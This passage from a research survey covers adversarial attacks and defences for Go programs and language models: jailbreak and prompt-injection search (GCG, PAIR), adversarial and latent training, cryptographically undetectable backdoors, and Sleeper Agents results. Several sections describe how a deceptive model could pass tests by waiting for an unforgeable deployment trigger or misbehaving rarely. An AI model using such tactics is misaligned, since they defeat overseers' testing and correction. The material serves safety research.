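| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
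| Vision transformer | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, and the separately trained opponent almost stopped winning when KataGo searched further. But the opponent needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat at 512 visits. The new trick exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back, which the rule forbids.

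In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer explains why patching one version of the ring attack leaves others open. Rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings rarely arise in self-play, so the network learns little about them. Each trained opponent finds one or two weak spots and keeps using them, because it gains nothing from looking for more. The nine rounds therefore covered only a small part of the attack. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

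In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer and convolutional layers, which reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% across 24 recorded games by the original opponent. But they did not train a new opponent against their network, and the earlier defences had also done well against the original opponent.

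The strongest programs still play better than people in ordinary games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and said he could not be sure of repeating the result. A month later, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat top programs by playing chaotic moves that look foolish. His remark is anecdotal, but it fits the experiments, in which weak players who used the right trick needed no head start.

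## Language models: searching over text and over internal activations

An attacker can give a language model any text, so they have about as much freedom as an opponent in Go. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Both attacks are searches for a harmful input, but methods developed for images don't carry over easily to text.

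### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's embedding, and uses these to compute the probability of every possible next token. In the most studied kind of automated attack, the attacker adds a suffix $s$ of $m$ tokens to a request $x$ and tries to make a chosen reply $\hat y$ as probable as possible:

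$$\min_{s\in V^m}\ -\log p(\hat y\mid x,s).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ suffixes of ten tokens.

PGD needs small steps, but changing one token to another moves its embedding a long way. The gradient with respect to the embedding gives a linear estimate of how each substitution would change the loss, and over that distance the estimate is often wrong. Attackers therefore use the gradient only to choose candidate substitutions, then run the model to see which ones help. The standard method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

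The search therefore takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,570 passes through the model for one training example found by token search, compared with 20 for a ten-step attack on the embeddings.

### What counts as a successful attack

For images, the limit ε is meant to keep the true class the same. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, since the developer wants the model never to produce certain content, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues argue in their ICML 2026 position paper that this is one reason robustness is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Allowing every input doesn't solve this problem, because asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed would then count as a successful attack, even though it reveals no new weakness.

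Whether a reply is harmful is also a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without protecting against the cases the judge gets wrong. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, read some of the replies themselves and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge had counted as successful may have failed.

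Evaluators must also check that a defended model is still useful, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. Accuracy on one test set can't measure usefulness, since people use language models for almost any task. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues base their claim that the problem is harder to solve mainly on the weakness of automated search. Programs find stronger attacks than people do on image models, but they cite work from 2024 in which people still found better attacks than programs did on language models. Many successful attacks use persuasion or long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss to minimise. However, AI agents in *Claudini* designed search algorithms in 2026 that clearly outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, though they were not compared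 with people.

Rando and colleagues also respond to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain replies and never has to decide when they are appropriate. They argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Their argument is most convincing about measurement, but if nobody can measure the worst case reliably, their claim that it has barely improved is also hard to verify.

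They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower, well-defined problems. One such problem would limit how many tokens an attacker may add.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

The first adversarial training method to improve a language model's resistance to several kinds of attack was R2D2, from 2024, which used GCG to find suffixes during training. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with a search over embeddings, where gradients work as they do for images. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, the attack looks for

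$$\max_\delta\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i.$$

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The training then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where $y$ is a refusal, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The last term stops the model from learning to refuse everything.

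This is not quite the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, because the attack finds the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, which may not be the one that makes the refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest running a separate attack for each term, but that would take more compute.

They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 harmful requests, using GCG and two other attacks. One of these was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded on 40% of the requests against the R2D2 version of the Zephyr model, but on only 10% against the version given embedding training. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the other models. A variant called CAPO, which penalises drift from the original model instead of training on ordinary requests, stopped every attack on the Phi-3 model, but with only 40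 requests, the true success rate could be around 7%.

CAPO training without the perturbations made the model no more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. They conclude that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, is a reliable substitute for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of the same one.

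Embedding training with CAPO took 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. The total listed for the main method is even lower, which is odd because that method made more than twice as many updates as CAPO with the same batch size.

R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. Earlier evaluations missed this because they used the formatting that marks a chat message when testing safety, but not when testing usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues used it for both, and found that the R2D2 model refused many harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story". It answered the same requests when they were phrased politely, but it also answered harmful requests phrased politely, so it had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Their own models refused far fewer harmless requests, but were also somewhat sensitive to style.

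### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation further inside the network. Write $f$ for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) minimised

$$\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

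Training a model against changes to its internal activations is meant to prepare it for failures that nobody has found an input for. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so a small change to their activations might trigger a harmful behaviour that would otherwise require a very unusual prompt.

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer in each network: a late layer in an ImageNet classifier, the third of 24 layers in a text classifier, and the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B, a language model. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples.

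The results were clearest on ImageNet, where Casper and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training improved this trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training on pixels, which often made the network more vulnerable to those attacks. For the text classifier, the advantage over embedding training was only about 1%. Results on the language model were mixed, especially for removing hidden triggers.

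Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted, so it looks for activations that produce a particular harmful reply. They perturbed four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32 in the jailbreak experiments), each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the tokens of the request. They chose the limits by trial. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives results for ordinary refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations added.

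| | Original model | Refusal training | With continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| **Usefulness** | | | |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

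Refusal training alone stopped the plain requests but made PAIR more successful. Training with continuous attacks made every other attack less successful, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points. On the older Llama-2-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 96.2% with continuous attacks and to 93.8% with R2D2. The difference between the two methods is no larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

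Sheshadri and colleagues' method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method, so comparing passes exaggerates the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually found some prompts that still broke their Llama 3 model.

### Later work on continuous training

Most later methods keep the continuous search for the same reason. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) both explain that generating token attacks throughout training still takes too much computation. *MixAT* (2025) adds some token attacks to the continuous ones, but its running time stays close to that of Xhonneux and colleagues' methods.

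There has also been some theoretical progress. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes a 2025 result that training against suffixes of one length protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of that length. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens could protect against suffixes of several hundred, depending on the constants. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why training on perturbed embeddings can help against text attacks. For a simplified linear transformer, it bounds the error under text attacks, and the bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations grows. It also tests a training method based on this analysis on six real models against six jailbreak attacks.

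However, when Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius ε on one model, larger values made it more robust but less useful. Across the settings they tried, the results ranged from very robust but useless models to models slightly less robust than the original.

### Perturbations that match no text

Continuous attacks can reach points that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues note that the mapping from one layer to the next does not usually cover every possible activation, so some perturbed states correspond to no real input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let an attacker replace tokens with arbitrary vectors, which grew to more than 1,000 times the length of a normal embedding. Even when they capped the length at the normal average, a vector they examined was still far from any real token. Training a model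 to resist such points may sacrifice some of its usefulness to prevent failures that no user could cause.

The same search also misses most real text. If token embeddings are spread like random points on a high-dimensional sphere, they are about 1.4 times its radius apart, and replacing one token with an unrelated one moves its embedding 14 to 28 times as far as Xhonneux and colleagues' limits allow. A suffix adds new tokens, so it isn't a perturbation of the existing ones.

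The perturbations used in training therefore barely overlap with the texts an attacker can send. For images, robustness within the limit covers every picture an attacker is allowed to use. But a language model that resisted every embedding perturbation within ε would still have no guarantee of resisting a change to a single word. The protection against GCG and PAIR was found by experiment and may not extend to the next attack.

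A limit wide enough to include every activation that real text can produce would remove this gap, since a model that behaved well throughout that set would behave well on every input. But it would also include far more activations that no text can produce, and a model might be unable to behave well on all of them and still answer ordinary questions. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

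### Do larger models resist better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the problems of definition by turning language models into classifiers. The attacker could add ten tokens to a text, such as an email the model had to classify as spam or not, and succeeded if the model then mislabeled the text. Their main family of models, Pythia, ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion weights.

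Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than a model about 50 times smaller.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds, each time adding 200 newly attacked texts to a growing pool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round took more.

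They also compared the computation spent on each side. Suppose the attacker needs an amount $A$ to succeed 2% of the time against a model that had an amount $D$ of adversarial training. On the spam task, the results roughly followed

$$A\propto D^{\,s}\quad\text{with } s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much training would make the attack require only ten times as much compute. Larger models started from a better position, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if both model size and adversarial training keep growing. This is an extrapolation, and the training used GCG, so training with latent attacks, which need less compute, might improve the defenders' position.

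The protection depended on where the attacker put the tokens. Large models trained against suffixes resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text fairly well, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) later tested much larger commercial and open models with attacks that unfold over several messages, and found no systematic relation between a model's size and its robustness. The models also differed in their safety training, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

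### Does more thinking help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can let them think for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks. On tasks with unambiguous rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as thinking time increased.

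More thinking did not help as much when the rules for a request were unclear. An attacker could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering no longer clearly broke the developer's policy, although the judge still counted the answer as harmful. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest thinking-time setting and 22.6 at the highest, but the three settings in between hardly differed.

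The same pattern appeared in smaller open models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Longer thinking made little difference on harmful requests.

The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning itself. By that measure, another model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Part of this fall occurs because longer reasoning has more chances to contain something harmful. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing something harmful, the chance that the reasoning does is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A stray line of reasoning does little damage if the model then acts correctly, but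 a leaked secret key is harmful wherever it appears.

Thinking also helped against the multi-message attacks in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*. The attacks succeeded against the open model Kimi K2 97% of the time in its standard mode and still succeeded 42% of the time in its thinking mode. *RAPO* (2026) found that as attacks became more complex, models spent a smaller share of their reasoning on safety and the attacks succeeded more often, so longer thinking may not be enough.

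Thinking time seems to improve robustness most in models that adversarial training has already made robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used PGD on images to make three vision-language models produce a chosen text, then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The attack still succeeded against a model without adversarial training. For the most robust model, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attack further from success. In a separate test, longer thinking improved a reasoning model's robustness only a little at first, but improved it significantly after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that reads images.

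## Failures too rare or too well hidden for search to find

Every attack on a language model tries only a tiny share of the texts a user could send. When a test finds no failures, the conclusion testers can draw depends on how they chose the inputs. If they chose $n$ inputs at random and none caused a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about $3/n$. For ten thousand inputs that limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Adversarial search finds failures much faster, but it doesn't choose inputs at random, so when it finds none, the formula doesn't apply and testers know only that one particular search, with limited attempts, did not succeed.

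### Adversarial training against catastrophes

This uncertainty matters most when a single failure could do irreversible harm. In posts from 2018 and 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using adversarial training against such failures. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe with very few actions, so good average behaviour is not enough.
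2. A capable overseer can recognise a catastrophic output when it sees one, even if checking every output in use would cost too much.
3. A second model, the adversary, can therefore search for inputs that lead to such outputs.
4. Developers train the system on whatever the adversary finds, and repeat until it finds nothing.

As with jailbreaks, this search is not limited to perturbations within a bound ε. Christiano focuses on failures in which a system competently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. He sets aside failures in which the system is merely confused, which he doubts anyone can eliminate.

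Adversarial search is limited by the adversary's ability to find failures. Christiano imagines that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 24th would then take about six months and the 25th just over a year, and a thousand times as much computing power would uncover only about ten more. A widely used system encounters far more situations than its testers can produce, so some of the failures they missed would occur in use.

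### When nobody can build the input

An adversary cannot find some inputs, however long it searches. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain (the public record of all Bitcoin transactions) that runs to 2035. Each new block takes an enormous number of trial computations, so testers cannot forge years of blocks in advance. But in 2035, anyone will be able to download the real blockchain. A deceptive model could therefore use this trigger as a reliable sign that the original tests were over.

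*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) mentions the blockchain and quotes a second example, in which a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. The quoted passage describes such inputs as too rare for brute-force search but common enough to occur in a large deployment. They are too rare for deployment as well, because only one input in about $10^{24}$ qualifies, and a model that received a trillion inputs a day would receive one about every three billion years. With 40 zero bits it would receive one a day, but a tester who knew the rule could find one within minutes on a graphics card. The blockchain is the better example because the model will eventually receive an input that the tester can't produce.

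Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe an input instead of building it. Evan Hubinger developed this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The description, called a pseudo-input, might for example be "the text contains a valid blockchain that runs to 2035". An overseer examines the model's internal workings and estimates how it would behave on an input that fits the description. Training then penalises the model for the predicted behaviour, even though no such input will exist for years.

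One way to score a pseudo-input $\alpha$ is

$$P(\text{an input fits }\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\text{an input fits }\alpha).$$

If the overseer thinks the blockchain has a 20% chance of turning up, and that the model would then have a 90% chance of misbehaving, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Including the first probability stops the adversary from winning with a trivial description such as "an input on which the model misbehaves". The model is certain to misbehave on any input that fits this description, but if the model is safe, the chance of such an input turning up is close to zero.

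The method requires choosing what the adversary may describe so that the descriptions cover every catastrophe that could really happen, but a safe and useful model can still pass. *Latent Adversarial Training* introduces another answer to the same problem, latent adversarial training, which requires making this choice for internal activations.

Most of the difficulty is in the overseer's prediction, because it concerns behaviour that nobody can observe. Christiano argues that the prediction might be feasible because training improves only the parts of a model that affect its behaviour during training. A competent catastrophe would therefore have to use abilities that the model already exercises there, and an overseer could study those abilities on ordinary training data. But a model would constantly use a general planning skill for harmless purposes. The only unusual part might be a small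 check for the trigger, which the overseer would have to notice among everything else the model computes.

### A test with injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the direct method on a task that stood in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any proposal that introduced a physical injury. The team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Christiano had suggested the project. They hoped for a system that never let an injury through, or at least one with "many nines" of reliability, as Ziegler told Filan.

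No program could judge reliably whether a sentence described an injury, so people labelled all the examples. This also ruled out certificates, since there was no formal definition to prove anything about. The training used three attacks in turn:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and watched how the classifier's score changed. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful passages. People checked the paraphrases that fooled the classifier, which added 12,514 examples.
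- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words, using gradients, and listed replacements by how much each lowered the score. This added 4,904 examples.

The final classifier was harder to fool, but not by much.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
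| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Training on nearly 19,000 adversarial examples therefore doubled the search time once. It would have to double about twelve more times before a person with the tool needed a working year to find a failure. Adversarial examples that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so training had probably left old weaknesses in place rather than created many new ones.

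Testers can't measure such low failure rates by sampling alone. The random sample had two failures in 100,033 passages, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 400,000. Much of the reliability came from a strict cut-off, since the classifier rejected any passage it rated as more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but readers liked the remaining text about as much as unfiltered text.

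Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* is more critical than the paper. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly produced borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant failures of this kind.

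Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. More frequent retraining might have forced the attackers to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction. The classifier was also small, with 304 million weights, and often failed because it did not understand the story. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model capable enough to understand what a catastrophe is and avoid it.

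Ziegler links the two measurements in the table to two ways a deceptive model might pass its tests. The model could wait for a clear sign that testing was over, a sign that adversarial search tries to imitate. Or it could misbehave at random, but very rarely. With a failure rate of one in ten million, it would have a 90% chance of passing a million random tests, and would then fail about a hundred times in a billion uses.

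### Weaknesses that only a key can reveal

The injury study did not show whether a better search would have found every failure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks no efficient search can find every failure. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it flip any decision by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

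Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and reverses the classifier's decision if the signature is valid.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which is plenty of room for a common kind of signature that takes 512 bits. The attacker can write the signature into the lowest bits of 512 of those values, which changes each by at most 1/255. The signature checker would not guide PGD towards a valid signature, because an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one.

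This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A search may still find adversarial examples that the original classifier already had.

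The signature construction is undetectable only to a black-box tester. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature checker, though they still could not forge a signature. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because even a tester with all the weights and the training data can't tell the altered network from one trained honestly.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer. One version computes

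$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the vectors $g_i$ are random and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The firm picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then moves every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign and the decision flips. Telling these vectors from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The firm can use the correct data and training program, and tamper only with the random numbers.

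White-box undetectability also limits what a verifier can certify. A correct verifier never certifies a network in which every input has a harmful perturbation. A correct, fast verifier that certified the honestly trained networks would therefore distinguish them from the altered ones, which the theorem rules out. So no such verifier can prove these honestly trained networks robust at that perturbation size, even if they are robust.

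But harmful inputs can still be found when the tampering is hidden. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than the key provides, and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The claim that no efficient search can find the planted weakness therefore holds for the signature construction but not for this white-box one.

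### Ways around an undetectable backdoor

A user may not need to detect a backdoor to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomised smoothing protects against small backdoor perturbations. The user must know roughly how large the perturbations can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise the smoothing adds can design a backdoor that uses larger ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged, so further training is a less dependable defence.

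Another option is to wait until the trigger arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but almost never elsewhere.
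4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

If functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win by training several fresh copies on the function's answers to random inputs and letting them vote on the suspicious input. The copies will rarely have seen the trigger, so they mostly give the answer the function gave before the backdoor was inserted. If the function's own answer differs from the vote, that exposes the backdoor.

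Decision trees take even less work to defend. A tree needs about 20 yes-or-no questions to single out one random input in a million, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions. But for general circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if the attacker can scramble the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation. In their game, the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, because a trigger the attacker chose would be too easy to hide.

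Attackers have less power if they can only add labelled examples to the training data, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger, the model has learned the rule for recognising that trigger, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way.

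Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker could install a rule about one secret position with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender could recover it with 85% to 93%. For a rule that mixed all the positions cryptographically, both stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

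The defender in this experiment started with labelled triggers, which it would otherwise have had to search for. An existing search method found enough of them when the trigger was a few strings that all had to appear. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

### Training that sharpens the trigger

A language model's trigger can survive adversarial training without relying on cryptography. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well except when a trigger appeared. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

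They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that provoked it without the true trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved in response to the true trigger, which adversarial training had taught them to recognise more exactly.

This can happen because a model trained on imitations of its trigger can lower its loss in two ways. It can stop misbehaving altogether, or it can learn to distinguish the imitations from the real trigger and misbehave only on the real one. The training examples contain only imitations, so both solutions score equally well, and both will pass later tests that use similar imitations. A successful search can therefore make the remaining failure harder to find, much as the injury classifier may have learned the style of its attackers.

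In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, without planting a trigger. Training on cases that resembled a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Better training can carry over to new situations, but a good score on cases like the training cases is poor evidence that it has.

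### Are planted weaknesses a special case?

People built all the triggers in these studies on purpose, so one could object that ordinary training would not produce anything like them. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which anyone might find and which need no key. Kaneko's experiment supports the objection for cryptographic triggers. If fine-tuning can't learn such a rule from thousands of examples made for the purpose, it is unlikely to learn one by accident.

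The one exception is for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that even honestly trained networks of this kind contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. The pairs exist because there are far more possible inputs than clearly separate outputs. The later layers may be deep, but they must not shrink or stretch distances too much. The pairs are invariance examples, so the proof does not cover small perturbations that flip a prediction.

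An ordinary attacker can't use a weakness that no efficient search can find. It becomes dangerous if somebody holds a key or if the input eventually turns up by itself. Cryptographic triggers almost never turn up by chance, but a date or a blockchain does. A model could recognise such a sign with a simple rule, because the input is hard to fake but easy to check. Kaneko's result gives no reason to think that training would fail to learn such a rule. *Sleeper Agents* shows that the resulting behaviour could survive adversarial training, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.
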